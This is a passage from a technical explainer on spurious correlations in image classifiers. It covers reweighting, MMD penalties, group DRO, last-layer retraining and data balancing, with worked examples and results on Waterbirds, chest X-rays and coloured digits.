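The family of possible populations includes an *unconfounded* one, in which bird and background are independent. There, the background carries no information about the bird, so the best predictor uses only X*. Such a predictor has the same error in every population in the family, because neither P(Y) nor P(X* | Y) changes. The best predictor for the unconfounded population is therefore also the best predictor with stable error. At a site with 90% agreement, a model that also used the background might have lower error, for example on blurred photographs, but it would do badly wherever the association reversed.

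### Weights and a penalty

The training data come from a population with the association, so each image gets the weight

u(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z).

This is the weight from the sepsis experiment, 1/P(z | y), multiplied by P(z). Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and the background matches the bird in 90% of the photographs. Each matching combination then makes up 45% of the data and each mismatched one 5%. If bird and background were independent, each combination would make up 25%. The weights are therefore 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 for the matching combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the mismatched ones.

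In a set of 1,000 photographs, the 50 waterbirds over land therefore count as 250. These weights alone would lead to the right predictor if data were unlimited, but with limited data, anything odd about those 50 birds also counts five times. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted photographs carry only about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

Makar and colleagues reduce this problem with a penalty. They split the network into a representation φ and a classifier h on top of it, and

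minimize Σᵢ uᵢ · loss(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ for Z = 0, φ for Z = 1).

MMD is the measure of distance between distributions that Veitch and colleagues used for product reviews. Here its averages also use the weights u. In the unconfounded population, X* is independent of the background, so a representation that contains only X* is not penalized.

For linear models, the penalty tightens a bound on how far the error in the unconfounded population can exceed the weighted training error. Let B be the most that images vary along the direction that separates the two average backgrounds, and R the most they vary in all other directions. With n images, a central term in the bound is proportional to √(R² + B²)/√n without the penalty, and to R/√n when training brings the penalty to zero. If B is three times R, the penalty shrinks this term as much as collecting ten times as many images would. These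 are only upper limits on the error, but they suggest that the penalty should help most when the background fills most of the picture.

### What goes wrong without the weights

This task is anti-causal, and Veitch and colleagues showed that anti-causal tasks call for a penalty within each label, not across all examples. The weights remove the association that would make a penalty across all examples wrong, so that penalty can be used here.

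A dataset might have 100 photographs with water backgrounds, 90 of them showing waterbirds, and 100 with land backgrounds, 10 of them showing waterbirds. A model that classifies every bird correctly predicts "waterbird" for 90 of the water photographs and 10 of the land photographs. If the similarity function is 1 for equal predictions and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 1.28 without the weights and 0 with them.

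To bring the unweighted penalty to zero, the model would have to predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. It would then be wrong on at least 80 of the 200 photographs. Reaching even 60% accuracy would require using the background, because a model that used only the bird could satisfy the penalty only by guessing. Makar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models. When the label and nuisance factor are associated, pushing the unweighted penalty below a certain level excludes the stable predictor.

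The penalty within each label is also correct for this graph and needs no weights, but it is harder to estimate. Networks train on small batches of images, and if 10% of the labels are positive, a batch of 16 contains only about two positive examples to compare across backgrounds. With batches of 16, the weighted penalty gave far more accurate models.

A network can also overfit the penalty, so that its representation looks independent of the background only on the training images. To choose settings, Makar and colleagues therefore discard every model whose weighted MMD on held-out images differs significantly from zero, then keep the most accurate of the rest.

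### Gulls, warblers and patients

For the bird task, Makar and colleagues pasted gulls and warblers onto photographs of water and land, and flipped 1% of the labels at random. They trained on data in which bird and background agreed 90% of the time, tested at a range of agreement rates, and repeated the procedure 20 times with new splits and pairings.

The full method beat the alternatives, and its lead was largest when the test data differed most from the training data. Weighting alone was the best of the methods without an MMD penalty. Random flips and rotations of the training images gave little protection because they don't change whether a bird appears over land or water. The penalty also improved performance in a second experiment where bird and background were unrelated in training, as expected from the bound.

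The researchers then tested how much each part of the method contributed. Using the weights in the training penalty made the largest difference, and choosing the settings in two steps helped further. A version with no weights at all was fairly stable across the test sets but inaccurate on all of them, like the model in the example above.

Makar and colleagues had hand-picked these 500 unusually clear backgrounds because many of the original "water" scenes showed little except reflected trees. With the original scenes, the results for associated data largely held, but the advantage on unassociated data disappeared.

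The X-ray task used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The researchers removed women without pneumonia until 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Overall, 30% of the patients had pneumonia. At these proportions, an X-ray of a woman without pneumonia gets a weight of 7, and one of a woman with pneumonia gets 1/3. The table shows the average AUC over five runs.

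| Training method | Association as in training | Sex and pneumonia unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty within each label, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Penalty across all films, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The gap between 0.75 and 0.62 probably overstates what the method achieves. Ranking every woman above every man would score 0.86 in the first column, where the shortcut works, so the ordinary network did worse there than the shortcut alone. Its results also varied about ten times as much between runs as those of the full method. The ordinary network seems to have suffered from unstable training as well as reliance on sex.

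Compared with weighting alone, which is a fairer baseline, the penalty added 6 points. The full method still lost 10 points between the columns, whereas a model that ignored sex would have lost none. Makar and colleagues also warn that their models for the bird task keep some dependence on the nuisance factor.

### The same labels without a graph

Anyone who has recorded Z can also sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label and nuisance factor, without using a causal graph. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original Waterbirds dataset to test this. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds against a land background. The paper's method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. During training, the algorithm keeps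 a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% when every group counted equally, and 91.4% with group DRO. But the gains required strong regularization, such as stopping early. A large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is near zero in all groups, group DRO has no high-loss group to focus on. Weighting the loss has the same weakness. A penalty on the representation can stay above zero even when the network fits every label, which may be part of why it helped Makar and colleagues.

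Group DRO covers every shift in their family without using the graph. Each population in the family mixes the same four groups in different proportions, so a model does at least as well on any mixture as on its worst group. Group DRO even covers changes in the share of waterbirds.

The graph gives a reason to expect that the right representation is independent of the background once the data are weighted. This independence justifies the penalty, and the group labels alone do not imply it. The graph also rules out the unweighted penalty, which uses the same labels and looks just as sensible. On the X-rays, adding the weighted penalty to a model that already used weights improved performance by 6 points, and adding weights to a model that already used the penalty improved it by 5. Makar and colleagues did not compare their method with group DRO, so their results do not show whether using the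 graph works better than a good method that uses only the groups.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used an even simpler method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The method works because the network had already learned what the birds look like during ordinary training. A network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

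A set with equal groups is a sample from an unconfounded population, so last-layer retraining has the same target as the weights u but chooses images instead of weighting them. However, it corrects only how the network uses its features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that the retrained models could still rely on shortcuts. A later section covers cases in which balancing the groups is not enough.

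### Waterbirds with current vision models

The bird results so far all used ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Developers now usually start from a much larger pretrained model and train only a simple classifier on its features. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tested DINOv2, which learns from images alone. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn to match images with captions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

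| Pretrained model | Ordinary classifier | Last layer fitted on balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 21 million parameters | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 91.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 92.2% |

The largest DINOv2 model, with no group labels or graph, does as well as the older methods did with group labels. But backgrounds still affect it. On one version of Spawrious, a harder benchmark, its worst-group accuracy was 52.4% with an ordinary classifier and 73.9% with balanced groups. The caption-trained models still depend heavily on the background. Zaazou and Thomas found that SigLIP 2's representation of a scene is close to the sum of its representations of the object and the background (a cosine similarity of about 0.9), so any classifier built on top can still use the background.

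Rammohan and colleagues reached 95.3% without group labels by using a small DINOv2 model to find the main object and giving a large one only the crops. This relies on human knowledge that the answer is in the foreground, which suits the bird images. It would not help with the X-rays, because a patient's sex affects the shape of the body and can't be cropped out. In such cases, a recorded label is still useful even with a strong pretrained model.

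### Pairs in place of labels

A person can supply a few pairs of photographs that differ only in the background, instead of labelling the background of every photograph. *GRIT*, by Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), uses such pairs to find the directions in a pretrained model's features that a classifier should ignore.

Suppose the features had only two coordinates. A gull might be at (1.0, 2.0) over water and at (1.1, −2.0) over land. The difference, (−0.1, 4.0), lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, so that coordinate mostly reflects the background. For k pairs with differences δ₁ to δₖ, GRIT computes

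Σ = (1/k) · (δ₁δ₁ᵀ + … + δₖδₖᵀ),

takes the r directions in which the differences are largest (the leading eigenvectors of Σ), and removes them from the features of every image. Any ordinary classifier can then use what is left. If r is too small, some of the background remains. If it is too large, information about the bird goes too.

Bai and colleagues made 240 image pairs by pasting the same bird onto land and water backgrounds, and used 512 features from CLIP. The table shows worst-group accuracy on their version of Waterbirds.

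| Training method | Without pairs | Penalty on differences within pairs | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

The pairs help every method, but group labels help more here. Group DRO without pairs beats ordinary training with pairs by almost 10 points. When group labels are available, GRIT adds only about 2 points, and its lead over the simpler penalty is within the noise. The pairs also don't fully replace group labels, because Bai and colleagues still used group labels on the validation images to choose r and the other settings.

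Pairs protect a model only against the shortcuts they vary. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are associated with the type of car. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4%. GRIT raised it to 56.7% with 256 pairs that changed only the background, 43.8% with 256 pairs that changed only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. Someone still has to list the shortcuts and judge whether changing them, for example by inverting the colours of an X-ray, leaves the label unchanged.

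Made-up images are most valuable when the training data contain no exceptions. If every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, two of the four groups are empty, so there are no rare combinations to weight up. Zaazou and Thomas found that ordinary classifiers on CLIP and SigLIP 2 then scored only 24.5% and 21.9% on the worst group. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds, averaged the representations, and trained the model to map every version to that average. This raised worst-group accuracy to about 92% for both models. In one test, 50 cut-out birds worked nearly as well as 5,000.

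The pasted birds and scenes came from the same collections as Waterbirds, which makes the test easier. But the method also raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on natural photographs of birds. Zaazou and Thomas say it would not work where the shortcut is part of the object, as with sex and hair colour in portraits. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) tries to extend pairs to that case by using an image generator to change a person's apparent gender while keeping their identity and hair colour. The edits inevitably change other things too, so the pairs are noisy.

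### Shortcuts nobody has named

The main limit of the weighted penalty, as Makar and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone must already know the shortcut. They suggest looking for candidate shortcuts with tools that highlight the parts of an image a model relies on, and leaving the decision to an expert in the field. They tested only nuisance factors with two values. For factors with more values, they propose comparing every pair of values, so ten scanners would require 45 penalties.

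Other methods try to infer the groups. A common approach is to train one network normally, assume that the images it classifies poorly are the exceptions, and give those images more weight when training a second network. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), one such method, LfF, had a worst-group accuracy of 79.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy was only 61.5% when the training data had no waterbirds over land and no landbirds over water, because there were no exceptions to find. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods of this type use group labels to choose their settings, so in practice they still rely on someone knowing the shortcut.

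*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for group labels by assuming that the shortcut occupies a small part of the image. It puts a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. The lens learns to repaint small parts of the image so that the classifier fails, and the classifier learns to classify the repainted image correctly. Because the lens is penalized for altering larger areas, it should erase a compact clue such as a logo and leave the object alone.

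When a coloured dot in each training picture revealed the class, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 75.1% to 28.5%, and the lens restored it to 70.5%. The lens helped less with a watermark across the whole image, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%. On chest X-rays, the classifier focused mostly on text in the corners without the lens, and more on the lungs with it. Müller and colleagues had no X-rays free of shortcuts, so they could not measure whether the classifier's diagnoses improved.

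They leave shortcuts such as backgrounds and lighting to future work. The X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied would also be difficult for the lens, because traces of the hospital were spread over most of each film, and in the X-ray experiment the lens could repaint only 0.25% of a film before it was penalized.

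## Digits with two planted shortcuts: choosing the constraint from the graph

The waterbird and X-ray experiments each involved one nuisance factor. Real images can differ in several ways at once, such as lighting, camera angle and background, and each may be associated with the label for a different reason. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) use a general graph to choose a separate constraint for each factor. Their best-known test uses handwritten digits that vary in colour and rotation.

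### Four relations between a nuisance factor and the label

Their *canonical graph* is a template with one part left blank. Some stable features of the input, X*, cause the label Y. For a digit, X* is roughly its shape. The stable features and the nuisance factors together produce the image X, so the graph always contains X* → Y and X* → X ← Z. The user fills in how each nuisance factor Z is related to the label, choosing from four possibilities:

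| Relation | Example with digits | Path from shape to Z through the label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A scanner tilts pages at random | None |
| Caused by the label | A clerk picks the ink after reading the label | X* → Y → Z |
| Confounded | Offices differ in both ink and labelling habits | X* → Y ← office → Z |
| Selected | An archive keeps some combinations of label and ink more often | X* → Y → filter ← Z |

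The constraints follow from d-separation. The image is a collider, so the path through it, X* → X ← Z, is blocked in every case, which leaves only the path through the label.

If Z is independent of the label, no such path exists. A representation that contains only the shape is then independent of Z, both across all images and among images with the same label.

If the label causes Z, the path between the shape and Z is a chain, which is open until we condition on the label. The shape is therefore independent of Z only among images with the same label.

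The other two relations lead to the constraints that Veitch and colleagues derived for helpfulness votes. Under **confounding**, where the label is a collider, the shape is independent of Z across all images but usually not within each label. Under **selection**, the shape is independent of Z within each label.

The canonical graph also covers the case where the label causes the nuisance factor, and it can include several factors with different relations at once.

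Environments can add another path between shape and colour. If one environment has more sevens and also more red images, shape and colour will be associated in the pooled data even if nothing else links them. In that case, the constraints hold only within each environment.

### One association with two explanations

The right constraint for one relation can be wrong for another, as an invented example shows. Of 800 digits, half are high (5 to 9) and half are low. The label is 1 for 75% of the high digits and 25% of the low ones.

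In one version, a clerk uses red ink for 65% of the images labelled 1 and 35% of those labelled 0. In the other version, the images come from two offices of equal size with the same mix of digits. One office uses only red ink and gives the label 1 to 90% of high digits and 40% of low ones. The other office uses only green ink and gives the label 1 to 60% of high digits and 10% of low ones.

| Share of images in red | High digits | Low digits |
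|---|---|---|
| Label causes colour: all images | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Label causes colour: labelled 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Label causes colour: labelled 0 | 35% | 35% |
| Office affects both: all images | 50% | 50% |
| Office affects both: labelled 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Office affects both: labelled 0 | 20% | 40% |

In the clerk's version, a network that uses only the shape satisfies the within-label constraint but violates the constraint across all images. In the offices' version, the reverse is true. Applying the wrong penalty would push the network away from a predictor that already ignores colour.

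Colour and label alone don't distinguish the two versions. In both, 65% of the images labelled 1 and 35% of those labelled 0 are red. Telling them apart requires the shape, which the network is supposed to find.

### What the result against fixed constraints assumes

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint on the representation works for all four relations. For any one constraint, there is some version of the graph, and some training dataset, for which the learned predictor's error will change between environments. They think this explains why existing methods, most of which always apply the same constraint, have mixed benchmark results.

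Wang and Veitch reach a similar conclusion for problems where the environments are known but nobody recorded the nuisance factor. They assume that the environments share all their causal relationships and differ only in an unobserved common cause of Y and Z. They prove that every such problem belongs to one of three families, each of which requires one of the three kinds of matching compared earlier for a lung opacity at two hospitals.

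However, the theorem of Kaur and colleagues depends on the arrow from X* to Y. If the label causes the stable features instead, as a disease causes changes in the lungs, every path from X* to Z through the label has an arrow from the label towards X*. The label is then never a collider on these paths, so conditioning on it blocks them under all four relations, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. A single fixed constraint is therefore enough for an anti-causal task, but the user has to know that the task is anti-causal.

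Even for causal tasks, the four relations require only two different constraints. Conditioning on the label is correct for three of them, including the independent case, where either constraint works. The choice of constraint therefore depends only on whether the association between Z and the label comes from a shared cause.

### From relations to penalties

The algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), turns the graph into a training objective in four steps:

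1. Name the nuisance factors and collect their values for the training images.
2. Classify each factor's relation to the label.
3. Read the matching constraint off the graph.
4. Train the network to minimize its prediction error plus a weighted penalty for each constraint.

The penalties use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the same measure of distance between distributions used in the experiments on reviews and birds. For the digits, the label causes the colour, so CACM compares the representations of red and green images separately for each label within each environment. With two labels and two environments, CACM adds four distances. Rotation is independent of the label, so CACM can compare images with different rotations without separating them by label. If each environment has its own rotations, CACM can compare environments instead, without a record of the angles.

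As with the penalties for text, a penalty of zero does not prove that the network ignores the nuisance factor.

### Colour, rotation and both

Kaur and colleagues first changed one factor at a time. On colour alone, whose association with the label reverses at test as in the original Colored MNIST, CACM reached an accuracy of 70.4%. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 50.0%, and ordinary training (ERM) 30.9%. DANN, which trains the representation so that a second network cannot tell the environments apart, scored lowest, at 20.7%.

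On rotation alone, every method, including ordinary training, scored about 61% to 62%. Rotation was not associated with the label, so a penalty had no shortcut to remove.

With both factors, CACM scored 54.1%, IRM 39.6%, and an MMD penalty that matches environments without regard to the label 24.1%. The MMD penalty scored low because matching the overall distribution of features between environments does not penalise the network for using colour. If the two labels are equally common, half the images are red in every environment, however strongly colour and label are associated.

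CACM has a clear lead, but the task has only two classes, so guessing would score 50%. An accuracy of 54.1% means the network mostly avoided being misled by colour but did not become much good at recognising digits. IRM's 50.0% on colour alone may have a similar explanation, since a network that always gives the same answer would also score 50%.

The comparison also favours CACM in two ways. CACM was given the colour of every training image, while the other methods were given only the environment each image came from. And the researchers selected models using data from the test environment, a practice that had inflated IRM's results in earlier experiments on coloured digits.

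Another gap between the theorem and the experiments is that the experiments include no confounded nuisance factor. Every nuisance factor in the image datasets is either caused by the label or independent of it. Conditioning on the label and the environment is valid in both cases, so one fixed constraint would have been correct throughout. Only a confounded factor would have needed a different constraint.

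### Imposing the wrong constraint

Small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, gives a fairer test of what the graph contributes. Kaur and colleagues made the lighting depend on the type of toy, then trained CACM with four constraints on lighting. The correct constraint gave 85.4% accuracy, and the three incorrect ones gave 72.7%, 76.2% and 79.7%. All four versions could use the same lighting labels, so the gain of 6 to 13 points comes from choosing the right constraint.

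The choice of constraint matters more as the penalty weight increases. At a high weight, accuracy under a wrong constraint fell below 40%, probably because the network can satisfy such a constraint only by discarding information about the label. The unweighted penalty failed on the bird photographs for the same reason. At a low weight, the network can leave the constraint largely unsatisfied.

When the camera angle varied as well, CACM scored 69.6% with the correct constraints and 65.1% when the researchers swapped the roles of lighting and angle. This 4.5-point loss is smaller than the previous one, and CACM with the correct constraints was almost 16 points less accurate than when only lighting varied.

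Kaur and colleagues also tested a version of Waterbirds with a second nuisance factor besides the background. The result is hard to use because the paper gives CACM's accuracy as 70.5% in the main results and 84.5% in an appendix.

### How much a person still has to specify

CACM requires much less than a full causal graph. The user has to name each nuisance factor, supply its values, say whether the stable features cause the label, and classify each relation, but doesn't have to describe the shape of a digit or list everything that affects an image.

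Data can settle part of the classification, because counting will show whether a recorded factor is related to the label. When the two are related, the data generally cannot show why, as the example of the clerk and the two offices illustrates.

This can be hard to judge for real data. Suppose that online comments mentioning religion are more often labelled toxic in some dataset. Websites that discuss religion more might also employ stricter raters, which would be confounding. Or the dataset might leave out most of the harmless comments about religion, which would be selection. The two explanations require different constraints, and both could be true. Kaur and colleagues suggest likely relations for three real datasets, of satellite images, tumour slides and online comments, but did not train any models on them. In all their image experiments, they created the associations themselves, so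 they knew the graph was right.

The recorded values at least allow the penalty to distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses simpler penalties, which shrink the weights of a linear classifier without using a record of the shortcut. If a useful feature and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may keep only the shortcut. A penalty on the squared weights shrinks the shortcut's influence but can also shrink the useful feature's. The paper does not test CACM's penalty, which avoids this problem by targeting colour directly but still needs images in which colour and label disagree.

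For digits, developers can also avoid classifying the relations. Wang and Veitch prove that if developers can produce every version of an image that differs only in the nuisance factor, training the network to represent all the versions alike yields the best invariant predictor, whatever the causal structure. Digits are easy to recolour or rotate. Choosing the right constraint is more useful when such edits are difficult, as with changing the lighting in a photograph of a solid object.

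### Letting the data choose the constraint

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to remove the choice. Their method, SaCRL, considers three constraints that correspond to Wang and Veitch's three families, and needs only to know which environment each example came from. During training, it measures how badly the current representation violates each constraint, then gives constraint k the weight

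exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ),

where Vₖ is the size of the violation. With violations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and β = 10, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training gradually raises β, so the method starts undecided and ends by concentrating on the constraint that fits best. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right constraint and still predict the label well, while satisfying a wrong one means losing useful information.

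This works only if the environments differ in enough ways to tell the constraints apart. On data generated from five problems based on published causal graphs, SaCRL chose the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs, and it did worst where the candidate structures were hardest to tell apart.

On Colored MNIST, SaCRL scored 45.2%, ordinary training 27.2% and IRM 21.3%, all worse than guessing. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low score to the wrong constraint, which is doubtful because a digit's shape predicts the label equally well in every environment, as IRM requires. CIRCE, which applies the constraint they consider correct, scored only 10.3%, about the same as a rule that looks only at colour. The differences seem to depend at least as much on how well each method trains as on which constraint it uses.

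They also tested natural differences between image collections. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. VLCS combines four photographic datasets, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles. The table gives average accuracy on the collection left out of training.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
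| IRM | 62.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 62.0% | 73.6% | 55.9% |
| CIRCE | 61.4% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| SaCRL | 64.3% | 78.7% | 59.6% |

The methods with a fixed constraint did no better than ordinary training, while SaCRL gained 2 to 4 points. The choice of constraint may not explain all of this gain, because SaCRL also concentrates on the environments where its error is highest. Behnam and Wang again used the test environment to select the penalty weight. For these results, they also froze the pretrained network, a small ResNet-18, and trained only a few layers on top. When they trained the whole network, with photographs held out, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four collections for a network pretrained on photographs, so this comparison left little room for improvement.

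CACM was not part of the comparison, so its performance on shifts that nobody planted remains unknown. But the PACS results suggest that choosing a constraint by hand would be difficult. SaCRL selected one constraint when photographs or cartoons were held out and another when paintings or sketches were. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected even the best-fitting constraint. None of the three candidate structures was exactly right for these images, so anyone who picked one from a graph would have picked an approximation.

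## Balanced training sets: what happens when the graph is ignored or incomplete

Many developers change the mix of the training data instead of adding a constraint, then train in the ordinary way. If most waterbirds in a collection appear over water, they drop typical photographs or repeat rare ones until bird and background are unrelated. Developers can do this without specifying a causal graph, but *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether balancing works depends on the graph behind the data.

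### Balancing labels and balancing pairs

The simplest way to balance a training set is to balance only the labels. *RSHallu* (2026), for example, adds misleading questions to its training data because multimodal models fine-tuned only on positive examples tend to answer "yes". Balancing the labels does not break the link between a label and a nuisance factor, and it can make the nuisance factor less balanced. Suppose a quarter of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, and all of these and a third of the rest come from a portable scanner. Half of all the X-rays then come from the portable scanner. Balancing the labels raises that share to two thirds.

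*Joint balancing* makes label and nuisance factor independent. It replaces the training distribution P with

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

The last three factors are the weights from the bird experiments. Developers can apply them to the loss, or drop and repeat examples in the same proportions. Either way, Q equals P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z), as if whatever linked Y and Z had been deleted and the rest of the graph left unchanged.

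### When balancing cuts the arrow and when it adds a new one

For an anti-causal task with a purely spurious association, that impression is correct. In the waterbirds data, balancing replaces P(Z | Y) with P(Z) and leaves the other factors unchanged. This gives the unconfounded population that Makar and colleagues aimed for. The best predictor in that population uses only X*, the part of the photograph that depends on the bird alone.

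In a causal task with confounding, balancing gives

Q(X* | Z) = Σ_y P(X* | Z, y) · P(y),

and P(X* | Z, y) depends on Z, because the label is a collider between X* and the source of Z. Balancing therefore creates an association between the useful feature and the nuisance factor that was not there before.

The invented film and shopping sites from the section on text show the difference. The useful feature is general praise on the film site and detail on the shopping site. Balancing gives each combination of label and nuisance factor the weight of 50 reviews.

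| Share of reviews with the useful feature | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Romances that contain praise | 68% | 50% |
| Horror films that contain praise | 32% | 50% |
| Cheerful product reviews that are detailed | 50% | 40% |
| Gloomy product reviews that are detailed | 50% | 60% |

Being about books does little to make gloomy reviews helpful, so the gloomy reviews that readers found helpful are mostly detailed. Balancing gives these helpful reviews more weight, which makes gloomy reviews as a whole look more detailed than they are.

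Sentiment also stays informative. In the balanced data, a detailed review is helpful 79% of the time if it is cheerful and 70% if it is gloomy. If nothing had linked sentiment to helpfulness, the figure would be 70% for both. Balancing narrows the gap from the original 90% and 50%, but a model trained on the balanced reviews can still improve its predictions by detecting sentiment. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. After balancing, a statistical test detected no association between the label and the nuisance factor (p = 0.34) but a clear one between the useful feature and the nuisance factor (p < 0.0001).

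They prove that balancing yields a predictor that is both stable and optimal if two conditions hold in the original data:

- Among examples with the same label, X* is unrelated to Z.
- Among examples with the same value of Z, the rest of the input is unrelated to both the label and X*.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The network must also learn features from which a simple final layer can remove the nuisance factor, and balancing cannot guarantee that. Schrouff and colleagues think this is why retraining the last layer on balanced groups has worked only for networks pretrained on large datasets.

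### Four graphs, four results

The experiments cover one case that meets both conditions and three that do not. In the digit tasks, the network had to tell low digits from high ones, and red or blue noise covered the top of each image. In the original data, the noise was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The review task used Amazon reviews with planted suffixes, as in the earlier experiments on helpfulness.

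| Task and training data | Data like the training data | No association | Worst group, no association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with an unlisted second factor, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with an entangled feature, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

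Balancing worked well on the simple digits. A classifier could predict the colour of the noise from the original network's internal features with 99.6% accuracy. After balancing, accuracy fell to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing.

For reviews, balancing made accuracy stable but low. The fall from 65.8% to 57.4% overstates the accuracy lost through balancing, because each model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, and the 65.8% includes whatever the planted suffixes contributed. Schrouff and colleagues treat this fall as the loss from balancing, but on reviews without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate than the other model.

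The unlisted factor was a green cross on the left or right of the image. Its side matched the label in about 85% of the original images. The researchers balanced only label and noise colour, so the network could still use the cross as a shortcut. The network scored 76.9%, which is less than it would have scored on the original images by using the cross alone, so poor training may account for some of the damage.

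In the entangled task, the training images had blue noise if the digit was high *or* Z was 1. Every training image with red noise therefore showed a low digit, even when Y and Z were balanced. In the test images, the noise colour depended on Z alone, so some high digits had red noise. The network apparently classified all of these as low, which would explain the 0.0%. This is a harsh test because it changes how the colour arises as well as how often Y and Z go together.

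But entanglement would cause errors even if only the association changed. Suppose a lung looks white on an X-ray if the patient has pneumonia or the film has inverted colours, and a model sees only whether the lung looks white. A balanced set of 400 films has 100 for each combination of disease and colour, so 300 look white and 200 of those show pneumonia. The model therefore gives every white film a 67% risk of pneumonia and every other film 0%. Its average prediction is 67% for inverted films and 33% for normal ones, although half of each kind show pneumonia. If it calls every white film pneumonia, its error is 25% on the balanced set, but 50% at a hospital where half the patients are healthy and all of their films are inverted.

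### Adding a penalty to balanced data

If balancing is not enough, a developer may add an independence penalty, like those used for reviews and birds. Schrouff and colleagues found that this can help, do nothing or make matters worse.

On the simple digits, a penalty within each label changed little. In theory, either penalty is compatible with balancing here, as on the waterbirds.

On the reviews, balancing the data conflicts with using the penalty. The right penalty for the original data makes predictions independent of the nuisance factor across all reviews. After balancing, the useful feature depends on the nuisance factor, so the same penalty discourages the model from using that feature. In the experiment, a medium or strong penalty on the original data made accuracy almost the same however strongly suffix and label were associated. On balanced data, medium penalties made the model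 less stable, and it was less accurate than models trained on the original data with similar penalties. This is better evidence of how balancing hurts performance in a causal task than the 57.4% figure.

On the entangled digits, the penalty within each label markedly raised worst-group accuracy at medium strengths, and brought accuracy without the association close to accuracy on the balanced data. With the green cross, the same penalty did more harm than balancing alone, reducing worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the network ended up relying only on the cross.

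### Diagnosing a failure without the graph

These different reactions suggest a way to find out what is wrong when nobody has a full graph. Schrouff and colleagues tried it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which about half the women and 7% of the men in their data had blond hair. The network had to detect blond hair without relying on sex. They assumed that the task was anti-causal and proceeded in three steps:

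1. Train on balanced data. If the worst group still lags well behind, one of the conditions for balancing probably fails.
2. Start from a pretrained network. If the differences between the sexes disappear, poor features were the problem.
3. Train on the original data with a penalty within each label. Good worst-group accuracy would suggest an entangled feature, and a collapse would suggest another factor.

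The table gives results on balanced test data. The last column is the difference in average output between men and women with the same hair colour.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Difference between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
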